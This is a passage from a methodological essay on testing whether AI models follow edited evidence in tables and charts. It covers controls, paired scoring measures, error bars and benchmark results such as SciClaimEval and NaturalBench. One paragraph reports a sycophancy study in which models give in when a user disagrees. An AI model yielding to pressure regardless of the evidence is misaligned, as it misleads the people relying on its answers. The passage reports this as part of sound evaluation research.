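If the tester has to redraw a chart to change its data, the control is a redrawn chart with the original data, because redrawing alone can raise a model's score. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the proprietary models averaged 3.4 points lower on redrawn scientific charts with new data than on redrawn charts with the original data. They did slightly better on the new data than on the original charts, so without this control, the new data would have seemed to make the questions easier. On the harder ChartMuseum questions, the drop between the two sets of redrawn charts was larger, from 57.1% to 44.7%.

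For a graph flip, the control mirrors the axis along with the plotted data and keeps the text readable. After a left-to-right flip, the line that rose from 2019 to 2023 slopes down in both the flipped chart and its control. A model has to read the years to see that the value falls in the flipped chart but still rises in the control. Similarly, the control for a top-to-bottom flip reverses the vertical axis so that zero is at the top and a line that slopes down shows a rising value.

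### Charts with inverted axes

Reversed axes also appear in published charts, where they mislead readers. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts, including 26 questions about charts with a reversed axis. The models averaged 28.1% on those 26 questions. Guessing would have scored 25.6% on the full set.

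Some of the questions come in matched pairs. CHARTOM, one of the sources, has 56 questions, each with an ordinary chart and a misleading chart of the same data. The distortions include inverted axes and three-dimensional effects. All 19 models did worse on the misleading charts. GPT-4o fell from 64.3% to 23.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 62.5% to 37.5%. People's average accuracy also fell, from 89% to 49%, in earlier studies.

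Reading the values seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Tonglet and colleagues had the open model InternVL2.5-8B write out the data behind each chart, it produced a correct table for only 15.4% of the charts with inverted axes, compared with 81.0% of the charts with a truncated axis, such as one that doesn't start at zero.

An inverted axis is therefore a hard control. A model that fails it may be relying on the convention that values increase upwards and years run from left to right, and may still give the same answer after other edits. A tester can check this by adding an easier control, such as changing the colors. GPT-5, the best of the newer models that Tonglet and colleagues tried, scored 55.9% on the misleading charts and 89.5% on ordinary ones, but many of the questions in the two sets are different, so the distortions may not explain the whole gap.

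Prior knowledge can also make a model look stable. Tonglet and colleagues found 22 questions about real-world charts that someone could answer from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the misleading chart and 50% with no chart. A model that remembers the facts can answer correctly even when the chart is drawn misleadingly, but if a tester changed the data, the same memory would lead it to the wrong answer.

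### One edited table, two claims

A tester can often get a control without another edit by asking about a second claim that the edit shouldn't affect. If an edit lowers A's score from 71 to 60, which is below B's score but above C's, "A scores higher than B" becomes false and "C scores lowest" stays true. Both claims are about the same edited table, so anything odd about its appearance is present for both. The claim about C detects a model that rejects every claim about an unfamiliar table, and the other claim detects one that ignores the table.

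One claim may be easier to judge than the other, which would make the comparison unfair. The tester can correct for this by adding an edit that changes the other claim's label instead. Raising C's score from 58 to 68 makes "C scores lowest" false and leaves "A scores higher than B" true. Each claim then has one edit that changes its label and one that preserves it.

An edit's effect depends on the claim, so testers also have to check edits that look harmless. Shuffling rows preserves most answers, but in *RobuT*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had to exclude questions such as "what is the last region listed on the table?"

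### RobuT and FREB-TQA

RobuT tests models that answer questions about tables. It contains 143,477 pairs of original and edited items, and all the edits are meant to preserve the answer. Annotators made edits such as renaming column headings, adding or hiding columns and rewording questions, and a program shuffled rows and columns. RobuT's main measure, "robustness accuracy", is the same as the stability rate. On questions about Wikipedia tables, it was 71.7% after row shuffling for TAPEX, a model trained for tables, and 90.2% for GPT-3 on a sample of 200 items. TableFormer, whose design makes it depend less on row and column order, reached 97.0%. GPT-3 was more stable than TAPEX under every type of edit but less accurate, answering 42.9% of the original questions correctly compared with 57.3% for TAPEX.

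Zhao and colleagues left out edits to cell values because these might change the answer and would take longer to annotate, so RobuT does not test whether a model responds when the data change. This is less of a problem for open questions than for claims, because a model that ignores the table will rarely answer an open question correctly. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) replaced whole tables with a single empty cell and found that six systems still correctly answered 3% to 9% of questions that require reasoning over Wikipedia tables. When claims have two possible labels, a model can get half the verdicts right by guessing.

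FREB-TQA also includes the edits to values that RobuT lacks. For each of 2,006 questions, annotators changed one or two values to change the answer, and separately made an edit that preserved it. In one example, the question is who received the fewest votes, and the answer is Olsson, with 4. Raising Olsson's votes to 361 changes the answer to Leslie, who has 15, while raising Leslie's votes to 1,500 instead leaves the answer as Olsson. Two people who had not made the edits answered a sample of 200 edited items and gave the intended answers 92.5% and 93.5% of the time.

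The table below shows how often each system went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on the questions about Wikipedia tables.

| System | After answer-changing edits | After answer-preserving edits |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | 14.6% | 8.0% |
| TAPAS | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.2% | 8.8% |
| OmniTab | 26.5% | 4.8% |
| TAPEX | 30.0% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA2 | 32.5% | 6.3% |

All six systems look fairly robust on the answer-preserving edits. Binder is the second worst on those edits but the best on the answer-changing ones. Zhou and colleagues think Binder handles new values well because it writes a program, such as a database query, and runs it on the table. These systems are far behind current models, but the results show that a ranking can depend on the kind of edit the tester uses. The measure is limited because it combines gains with losses and doesn't show whether a system that became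 wrong had repeated its old answer.

Newer tests also use both kinds of edit. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) applies them to logic problems. On FOLIO, a set of problems in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from premises, every model except Qwen sometimes repeated its original answer after an edit that changed the correct one. Qwen's accuracy also fell sharply, but the paper suggests this was because it had trouble with the reasoning. *TrustDABench* (2026) has 2,340 edits to data-analysis tasks. Some preserve the meaning, and others make the task unanswerable, so the model should decline to answer.

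### Editing in both directions

Label-changing edits should also run in both directions, from supported to refuted and from refuted to supported. In SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues edited evidence only when it supported the claim, so every edited item is refuted and every supported item is unedited. A model that detected the edits could get every item right without judging any of the claims. A clean legend swap leaves nothing to detect, but a chart with added data points might look odd, and models may have reached some correct verdicts on such charts by noticing the edit.

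A general tendency to answer "refuted" causes a similar problem. Suppose a model ignores the evidence and answers "refuted" at random 80% of the time. Among the supported claims it first judges correctly, 80% of its verdicts will change to "refuted" after the edit, which looks like a good follow rate. When the edit instead makes a refuted claim supported, only 20% of its initially correct verdicts will change.

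To test whether a model can move from "refuted" to "supported", the tester starts with a claim that the original evidence refutes and edits the evidence to make the claim true. Papers contain few false claims about their own tables, so the tester usually has to write these claims, which gives up SciClaimEval's advantage of using only sentences by scientists. Adding label-preserving edits to the supported items would keep that advantage and give the dataset edited items with both labels, but it still wouldn't test this change. Success at moving from "supported" to "refuted" isn't enough to assume a model can do the reverse, because in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment on language inference, how often a model gave the new label depended heavily on which answer it had to change from and to.

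In the three-row table, reversing the claim is enough to cover both directions, as in the symmetric test set that Schuster and colleagues built for FEVER. Adding the row swap gives each claim a label-preserving edit as well:

| Claim | Original | Names swapped | Whole rows swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores higher than B | supported | refuted | supported |
| B scores higher than A | refuted | supported | refuted |

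A model that rejects every edited table gets only half of the verdicts on those tables right.

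## Scoring the pairs

Suppose a tester has 200 claims, each paired with a table or chart and labeled either supported or refuted. A model judges 160 correctly. The tester then edits every table or chart to reverse the correct label and asks again. Of the 160 correct verdicts, 104 switch to the new label and 56 stay the same. Of the 40 wrong verdicts, 28 stay the same and now match the new label by accident.

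| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 104 | 56 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The model's accuracy falls from 80% to 66%. This drop of 14 points understates the problem, since the 28 accidental successes cancel out half of the 56 failures. The tester also makes a label-preserving edit to each original item, and 16 of the 160 correct verdicts change. These counts give five scores:

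| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | verdicts that move to the new label ÷ items first judged correctly | 104 ÷ 160 = 65% |
| Persistence | original verdicts repeated after a label-changing edit ÷ items first judged correctly | 56 ÷ 160 = 35% |
| Stability rate | verdicts unchanged after a label-preserving edit ÷ items first judged correctly | 144 ÷ 160 = 90% |
| Pair accuracy | items judged correctly before and after a label-changing edit ÷ all items | 104 ÷ 200 = 52% |
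| Difference in change rates | change rate after label-changing edits − change rate after label-preserving edits | 65% − 10% = 55 points |

Pair accuracy equals the accuracy before the edit times the follow rate (0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52). The same 52% could also come from a model that judges every original item correctly and follows 52% of the edits, or from one that judges only 52% of the originals correctly and follows every edit. The second model has trouble judging claims, but it responds to the evidence whenever it gets the original right. Gardner and colleagues apply the same all-or-nothing rule to larger contrast sets and call the measure contrast consistency.

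The follow rate distinguishes these two models, but it leaves out every item the model initially got wrong. A model that judged 20 of the 200 claims correctly and followed all 20 edits would have a follow rate of 100%. Persistence doesn't show why the model repeated its verdict, and a high stability rate may only mean that the model ignores the table.

All three careless models described earlier score zero on the difference in change rates, because each changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit. However, a model with change rates of 95% and 40% scores 55 points, the same as the model in the example, although it is much less stable. Testers should report both rates along with the difference.

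If each item has several label-preserving edits, the tester can also measure the share of verdicts that stay the same under all of them. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) calls this share *retention*. It is stricter than the stability rate for a single edit. If each of three edits independently leaves 90% of verdicts unchanged, only about 73% stay the same under all three.

### When there is a third answer

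With two labels, a correct verdict that changes must move to the new label, but with a third, such as "not enough information", it can also move to another wrong answer. Suppose 40 of the 56 failures in the example repeat the original verdict and 16 move to "not enough information". The follow rate is still 65%, persistence is 25%, and the other 10% moved to the third label. Counting those 16 as persistence would suggest that the model ignored the edit even though its verdict changed. Counting every changed verdict as a success would raise the follow rate to 75%.

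Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used this three-way split for questions with open answers. In one example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about whom the United States fought in the First World War. They counted how often a model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. Their *memorization ratio* is the number of original answers divided by the total of original and substitute answers. In the example with three labels, the ratio is 40 ÷ (40 + 104), or 28%.

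The ratio leaves out other answers. A model that gives the original answer 5% of the time, the substitute 5% of the time and something else 90% of the time has a ratio of 50%, the same as a model that splits its answers evenly between the original and the substitute. One of the models that Longpre and colleagues tested rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and gave the original at most 20% of the time, which means many of its answers were neither. A low ratio can also be misleading because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have known the original answer.

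### What guessing would score

| Model | Accuracy, averaged over both versions | Pair accuracy | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same verdict both times | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| The example | 73% | 52% | 65% |

A model can do better than chance on single items and still have a pair accuracy close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Ho and colleagues report that the lowest-ranked system in the SciClaimEval competition had an accuracy of 60.8% but a pair accuracy of 26.9%. It strongly favored the label "supported", so it often got only one version of a pair right.

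*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows which pair accuracies are possible at a given accuracy. The model in the example got 292 of 400 verdicts right and 108 wrong. If each wrong verdict falls in a different pair, 108 of the 200 pairs contain an error and 92 are fully correct, for a pair accuracy of 46%. If the wrong verdicts fall two to a pair, only 54 pairs contain an error, and pair accuracy is 73%.

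To place a model within this range, Johnson and Marasović consider every way of distributing the same number of correct verdicts over the pairs. *Relative consistency* is the share of these arrangements in which pair accuracy is no higher than the model's. For the example it is about 24%, so the model gets both versions right slightly less often than expected if its correct verdicts were spread at random. In Gardner and colleagues' study, a grammar parser and a reading-comprehension model had nearly the same pair accuracy, 17.3% and 17.6%. The parser's accuracy was 55.3% and the other model's was 40.1%, which gives relative consistencies of about 0% and 98%. The measure assumes that all items are equally difficult, which is rarely true.

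When a system's pair accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, the highest it can be, this can be a warning that the system used both versions of the evidence to choose its labels. A system that always gives the two versions opposite labels gets both right or both wrong, so the two scores are the same. One system in the competition that used the pairing scored 85.9% on both measures. The best system that judged each version on its own had a similar accuracy, 86.5%, but a pair accuracy of 73.8%.

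### Group scores in NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) extends pair scoring to groups of four items. Each group combines two similar photographs with two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions image-matching models had mixed up. ChatGPT then wrote the questions from the captions, and two people checked each answer. The benchmark reports accuracy on single items, the share of questions answered correctly for both photographs, the share of photographs with both questions answered correctly, and the share of groups with all four answers correct.

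| | Single items | One question, both photographs | One photograph, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

Much of the gap between the first and last columns arises because a group counts only if all four answers are right. A model that gets each answer right with a probability of 0.861, independently of the others, gets all four right 55% of the time, which is almost exactly o3's score. The same calculation gives 90% for people, 44% for GPT-4o and 10% for BLIP-2. People do better than this, probably because their mistakes cluster in the hardest groups. GPT-4o and especially BLIP-2 do worse. According to *NaturalBench*, models often give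 the same answer to a question whichever photograph they see, which fails the whole group. This is why BLIP-2 scores above chance on single items but below it on groups.

To estimate the effect of this habit, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers. They then shifted the cutoff between the answers in each group until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. This suggests that the model often gave an answer a higher probability for the right photograph, but its preference for one answer hid this. Part of the gain comes from the task becoming easier. There are only six ways to give each of two answers twice, so a guesser now succeeds one time in six instead of one in sixteen. The adjustment also requires knowing which items belong together.

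Similar questions arise with *Winoground* (2022), a dataset in which models match two images with two captions. To pass under its group score, a model must score both correct matches above both wrong ones. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance level as one in six. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that group scores understate what models can do, because a model can prefer the correct overall matching and still fail one of the comparisons. It proposes giving credit whenever the correct overall matching scores highest.

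This kind of credit makes sense if a model will see both versions when it is used. Someone checking a paper has only one table, so pair accuracy on separate verdicts is closer to the real task. In the SciClaimEval competition, the organizers' baseline picked the version supporting the claim 81.9% of the time when it saw both, but its pair accuracy was 61.1% when it judged them separately. Chance is 50% for the first score and 25% for the second.

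A group score reflects the difficulty of the pairs as well as the model's use of the images. GPT-4o got all four answers right in 72.5% of groups when the researchers paired photographs at random, compared with 38.3% when they chose photographs that were easy to confuse.

### Verdicts that change without an edit

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a verdict can change even if the evidence does not. Suppose the tester in the example asks about the 160 correctly judged items again without edits, and 8 verdicts (5%) change. After the label-preserving edits, 16 (10%) changed, so roughly half of those changes might have happened without the edits.

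Setting the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't always prevent it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models decide which of two answers to a prompt was better, and repeated each comparison ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, averaged over items, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were concentrated in close calls. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

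Random changes can make a model appear to follow the evidence. For example, a model might answer "supported" 60% of the time on a claim, whatever the table shows. If it correctly answers "supported" at first, it has a 40% chance of giving the new correct label after the edit. It also changes its verdict 40% of the time when asked again without an edit, so subtracting one rate from the other correctly gives zero.

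Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this kind of subtraction to study whether models give in when a user disagrees with them. They compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's objection. When they started the conversation with an answer that the model itself rarely gave, nine of ten models often went back to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said. The same could happen after an edit if a model's correct first verdict was a lucky exception, and the tester would wrongly count the change as following the evidence.

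Rerunning the original question cannot replace a label-preserving edit, because harmless changes to the input can affect results much more than a rerun does. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rewording prompts without changing their meaning caused about 58 times as much variation in one small model's results as rerunning the same prompts.

The tester can reduce random variation by asking about each version several times and averaging the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the benefit for a test where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repeated asking can't reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering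 the temperature to reduce variance. In the same example, temperature zero turns every probability of a correct answer into 0 or 1, which triples the variance from the choice of questions.

### Counting only the items first judged correctly

The follow rate covers 160 of the 200 items. The usual reason for leaving out the other 40, given in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), is that there is no need to edit items that already confuse the model. But the 160 items may be easier than average, and a model may be better at following edits to easy items.

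Pan and Pan (2026) measured this bias in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value in each and computed the new answer with a program. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 original problems. After the edits, it gave the new answer on 50.7% of all problems but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points in the same direction, though two of these could be due to chance. Differences in the number of steps accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap.

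The gap has an exact formula. Let *C* be 1 if the model is correct before the edit and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be the same for the edited version. Then

gap = Cov(*A*, *C*) ÷ P(*C* = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if being correct before the edit goes together with being correct after it. In the 200-item example, the gap is (0.52 − 0.80 × 0.66) ÷ 0.80 = −0.01, or the 65% follow rate minus the 66% accuracy on all edited items.

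Pan and Pan recommend scoring all items whenever the new answer is known. This works well in arithmetic, where a model that repeats a wrong number will rarely be right after the edit. It works less well with two labels, because a model that repeats a wrong verdict is always right after the edit. In the example, the model became correct this way on 28 of the 40 items it first judged wrongly. That is 70%, higher than the 65% of initially correct items on which it followed the edit. Testers using two labels should therefore report the follow rate and publish the four counts.

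Luck adds to the selection problem, since some of the 160 items were selected only because the model happened to answer them correctly that time. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) describes a similar effect in a copy of a well-known image dataset. Its builders selected images using noisy human ratings, and once used for selection, those ratings gave biased estimates of the true values. A tester can avoid the problem by selecting items from one run and rerunning the original items for the comparison.

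Selection also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose a second model judges 120 of the 200 claims correctly and follows 84 of the edits. Its follow rate is higher than the first model's, at 70% compared with 65%, but its pair accuracy is lower, at 42% compared with 52%. Its follow rate may be higher because the 120 claims it judged correctly are easier. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) warns about the same problem in tests of social bias that count only the questions a model answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* deals with it by comparing its eight models only on questions they all first got right. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to questions that are easy enough for the weakest model.

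### Error bars and paired tests

A different set of 160 items would have given a somewhat different follow rate. Miller gives the standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items as √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For the follow rate of 65%, this is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 160), or 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7 points, from 58% to 72%. A model with a follow rate of 70% on a similar set might therefore be no better than this one.

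The formula is unreliable for small sets. If a model follows all 20 of 20 edits, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, another standard method, runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such alternatives when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

Both methods assume that the items are independent, but several edits to the same table are not. If the tester makes three label-changing edits to each of the 160 items, the formula treats them as 480 separate verdicts and gives an interval of only 4 points either way. But if the model always treats the three edits alike, they provide no more information than one edit per item, and the interval should still be 7 points either way. Miller calculates *clustered* standard errors, which allow for this dependence. On a reading test with many questions about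 each passage, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. The tester can also draw random samples of the items repeatedly and see how much the score varies. Each sample has to consist of whole source items, with all their edits, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. Claims from the same paper may also be linked, and SciClaimEval has 1,633 items from only 180 papers.

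When two models judge the same items, the tester should compare them item by item. The same items are usually hard for both models, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

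McNemar's test is a common paired test for results that are either right or wrong. It uses only the items whose results differ between two conditions, and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In the example, 56 items went from correct to wrong after the label-changing edits and 28 went from wrong to correct. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000, so the fall in accuracy from 80% to 66% is unlikely to be due to chance.

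The test needs the result for each item, not just the totals. Label-preserving edits changed 16 of the 160 correct verdicts, and asking again without an edit changed 8. If these were 24 different items, the split is 16 to 8, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. If the 8 were all among the 16, 8 items changed only after the edit and none changed only on the rerun. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, which would be good evidence that the edits affected the model's verdicts.

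## What edited tables and charts have shown about models

Gupta and colleagues used their edited Wikipedia tables to test a model based on RoBERTa, which was close to the best available in 2021. The model chose the correct label from three options on 74.9% of ordinary items. The majority verdict of human annotators matched the label on 84.0% of these items, and a model given only the claim, without the table, scored 60.5%.

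For the main experiment, the researchers took items labeled supported or refuted and edited the tables so that they no longer matched the real world. Some edits preserved the label and others reversed it:

| Accuracy | Original tables | Edited, same label | Edited, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with claim and table | 72.0% | 69.7% | 44.0% |
| Claim-only model | 60.9% | 58.2% | 27.7% |

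The false facts did little harm by themselves. The model's score fell only about 2 points when the label stayed the same, compared with 28 points when the edit reversed the label. But the two sets are not well matched. In the label-preserving set, each claim moved to another table along with the value it described, so its wording still went with the same label. A model that guessed from the wording could do well on this set without reading the tables.

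On 45% of the items with reversed labels, the model was right about the original table and wrong about the edited one. It was right about 72% of the originals, so its follow rate was only about 38%. Wrong labels can't explain most of these failures, because the annotators found errors in about 13% of the labels in their own check.

The wording of the claims probably explains more of the failures than memorized facts do. In about three quarters of the failures, the claim-only model was also right about the original, so the wording alone could have given the answer. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rest, where the claim-only model was wrong, to facts RoBERTa learned in training.

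The 54% error rate mentioned earlier for deleting the relevant rows understates the problem, because it is an average over the model's three possible first verdicts. When the model had first answered "supported" or "refuted", it failed to switch to "not enough evidence" 76% and 79% of the time, respectively. When it had first answered "not enough evidence", which remains correct after a deletion, it went wrong 8% of the time. The researchers also deleted rows one at a time to find out which ones affected each verdict. The model judged 70% of 4,600 items correctly, but only 21% of the items had a correct verdict that depended on all the relevant rows.

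Further training on 100 items with altered claims did not solve the problem. The model's accuracy on claims rewritten to reverse the label rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%.

Early models that could read images also did badly on edited evidence. *HallusionBench* has 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and 1,129 yes/no questions, including 62 about edited charts and 69 about edited tables. GPT-4V had the highest overall accuracy of the 15 models tested, but it answered only 38.4% of the questions about edited images correctly, slightly below the benchmark's random baseline of 39.1%. It scored 79.6% on the questions the benchmark classes as easy. One edited map swapped Delaware and Arizona, but GPT-4V answered a question about which state was farthest north the same way as it had without a map.

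These scores combine charts and tables with optical illusions, videos and posters, so they don't show how often GPT-4V misjudged an edited chart. *HallusionBench* also doesn't report human scores or a separate score for edits that shouldn't change the answer. Its low scores could come from repeated answers or misreading. When the researchers sorted GPT-4V's errors, they attributed 46% to misreading and 22% to prior knowledge, and could not assign the rest.

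### Scientific tables and figures

SciClaimEval allows a more detailed analysis because it records which edit produced each item. Ho and colleagues tested 11 models on the dataset, giving them both tables and figures as images and asking them to reason step by step.

The best model was OpenAI's o4-mini. Its macro-F1 score on tables was 85.4 in the development set and 81.7 in the test set, compared with 87.9 for the people who judged a sample. On figures it scored 78.1 and 75.4, compared with 89.6 for people. o4-mini did clearly worse on figures than on tables, but people did not.

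The weakest models hardly responded to the edits. LLaVA-Vicuna-13B, an open model, got both versions right for only 0.2% of the test pairs, so it nearly always gave the two versions the same verdict or got both wrong. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision reached 14.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Larger models did better in the InternVL3.5 family, where pair accuracy on the test set rose from 20.6% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 42.0% for the largest (38 billion).

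Ho and colleagues report the results for each edit separately for the development and test sets. Combining the two sets gives the following pair accuracies for o4-mini and for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the best open model in most of the comparisons:

| Evidence | Edit | Pairs | o4-mini | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Change cell contents | 309 | 71% | 60% |
| Table | Swap names of rows or columns | 164 | 67% | 54% |
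| Table | Add or remove rows or columns | 14 | 50% | 43% |
| Figure | Flip a graph | 40 | 63% | 40% |
| Figure | Swap names in the legend | 103 | 61% | 35% |
| Figure | Swap category names | 36 | 50% | 47% |
| Figure | Exchange graphs | 19 | 47% | 37% |
| Figure | Other | 98 | 51% | 39% |
| Table | All edits | 492 | 69% | 57% |
| Figure | All edits | 296 | 56% | 39% |

The gap between tables and figures is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the figure edits are less certain. Ho and colleagues conclude that category swaps and exchanged graphs are generally harder than flips, but Qwen3-VL-30B did better on category swaps than on flips. For o4-mini, the 95% confidence intervals are about 34% to 66% for category swaps and about 47% to 78% for flips, so the two could be equally hard.

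How much an edit changes the picture doesn't seem to determine how hard the edit is. Exchanging graphs changes the picture about as much as flipping one does, yet o4-mini got only 9 of the 19 graph-exchange pairs right. It did about as well on legend swaps as on flips, even though a legend swap changes the picture very little.

Swapping names is the only edit in the dataset that works similarly in tables and figures. For o4-mini, pair accuracy was 67% for swapped row or column names in tables and 58% for legend and category swaps combined in figures. The 9-point difference could be due to chance. The claims also differ, because nobody made the same swap in a table and a chart of the same data.

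Ho and colleagues do not report follow rates, so it isn't clear how many of the failed pairs the models had misjudged before the edit.

In Ho and colleagues' results, o4-mini's low scores on the 67 figure claims with no edited version are misleading. Its macro-F1 was 43.1 in the development set and 41.4 in the test set, and they suggest that these claims are unusually hard. But macro-F1 averages the scores for the two labels, and all 67 claims are labeled supported, so a model that makes even one mistake scores below 50. Together, the two scores correspond to 49 correct verdicts out of 67, or 73%, which is not far below o4-mini's results on the other figures.

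### Newer models on the same items

Bao and colleagues tested newer models on the development set, with each version of the evidence judged separately. The table below shows some of their results next to Ho and colleagues' results for o4-mini. The o4-mini scores for tables and figures are macro-F1, which is close to accuracy here.

| Model | Tables | Figures | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 74.4 |
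| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 79.6 | 69.9 |
| o4-mini | 85.4 | 78.1 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.9 | 78.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.3 | 64.5 | 45.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bao and colleagues added later, had a pair accuracy of 70.2%.

Most of the progress since o4-mini has been on figures. Claude Fable 5 scored 7 points higher than o4-mini on figures and less than 2 points higher on tables. The comparison is fairer for figures, because Bao and colleagues gave their models a text version of each table along with the image, while o4-mini had only the image. The gap between table and figure scores has nearly closed for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it is still about 8 or 9 points for Gemma-4-31B and Claude Opus 4.8.

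Progress in pair accuracy looks smaller. Claude Fable 5 is about 6 points ahead of o4-mini, and with 352 pairs, the confidence interval around each score extends about 5 points either way. The gain may be small partly because there is little room left to improve. Nobody has measured people's pair accuracy on this dataset, but it would be about 77% for tables and 80% for figures if their mistakes on the two versions were independent. Some of the labels were also wrong when Bao and colleagues ran their tests.

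However, a system can score higher than 74.4% without comparing the two versions. In their overview of the competition, Ho and colleagues report that one of the two leading teams scored 82.7% on the development set without this comparison and 94.3% with it. The other leading team, Bao and colleagues, scored the 74.4% with Claude Fable 5. Several teams tried to make the judgment more rigorous by writing code. Takasu Lab, whose system was the best on the test set at judging each version on its own, checked parts of the claims with Python. But writing code did not guarantee a good result, since the lowest-ranked team had also explored a version of this approach, using queries in the logic language Prolog.

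Bao and colleagues also give enough detail to work out a follow rate. They combined the scores of three models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemma-4-31B, and counted the verdicts on the 352 pairs:

| Verdict on the original | Verdict on the edited version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Refuted | 253 |
| Supported | Supported | 65 |
| Refuted | Refuted | 31 |
| Refuted | Supported | 3 |

The combination judged 318 originals correctly and followed 253 of the edits to them, a follow rate of 80%. It repeated its verdict on the other 65. Because it judged each version separately, the follow rate can also be calculated as if the edited version had come first. It judged 284 edited versions correctly and also judged 253 of their originals correctly, a follow rate of 89%. The rates differ because, when it gave both versions the same verdict, it tended to answer "supported".

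The combination reversed the correct verdicts in only 3 pairs, so nearly all its failures came from giving both versions the same verdict. A system that compares the two versions can avoid this error.

Legend and category swaps were the hardest edits, even for a combination of models that could use the fact that the two versions were paired. It got 97% of pairs right when annotators had changed cell contents, 93% for swapped row or column names and for flipped graphs, 89% for legend swaps and 80% for category swaps. There were only 23 category swaps, but o4-mini also had one of its lowest scores on them. The two systems' scores are not comparable, because o4-mini judged each version separately.

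Results from the competition suggest caution about any ranking of the edits. No single operation was hard for every team. One leading team's accuracy on exchanged graphs was 16.6 points below its average for figures, while two lower-ranked teams made no mistakes on them. The original test set has only nine pairs with exchanged graphs, so a few errors change a team's accuracy substantially.

The competition also let teams use text versions of the tables, but these did not improve Takasu Lab's pair accuracy, which was 73.8% with images and 71.3% with tables in JSON, a structured text format. Errors in the JSON files, which GPT-5-nano had produced from the papers' tables, may partly explain this. When Ho and colleagues checked 100 of the files for the original dataset, 19 did not match the original table and another 22 had minor faults. The result therefore doesn't show that models read an image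 of a table as well as they read clean text.

SciClaimEval has no edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged, so the 80% follow rate may include some verdicts that changed only because the edit was noticeable. The combination of three models rejected 34 of the 352 originals (about 10%), so it did not reject everything, but nobody has measured how often it would reject a chart with an edit that doesn't affect the claim.

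### Charts that contradict what a model knows

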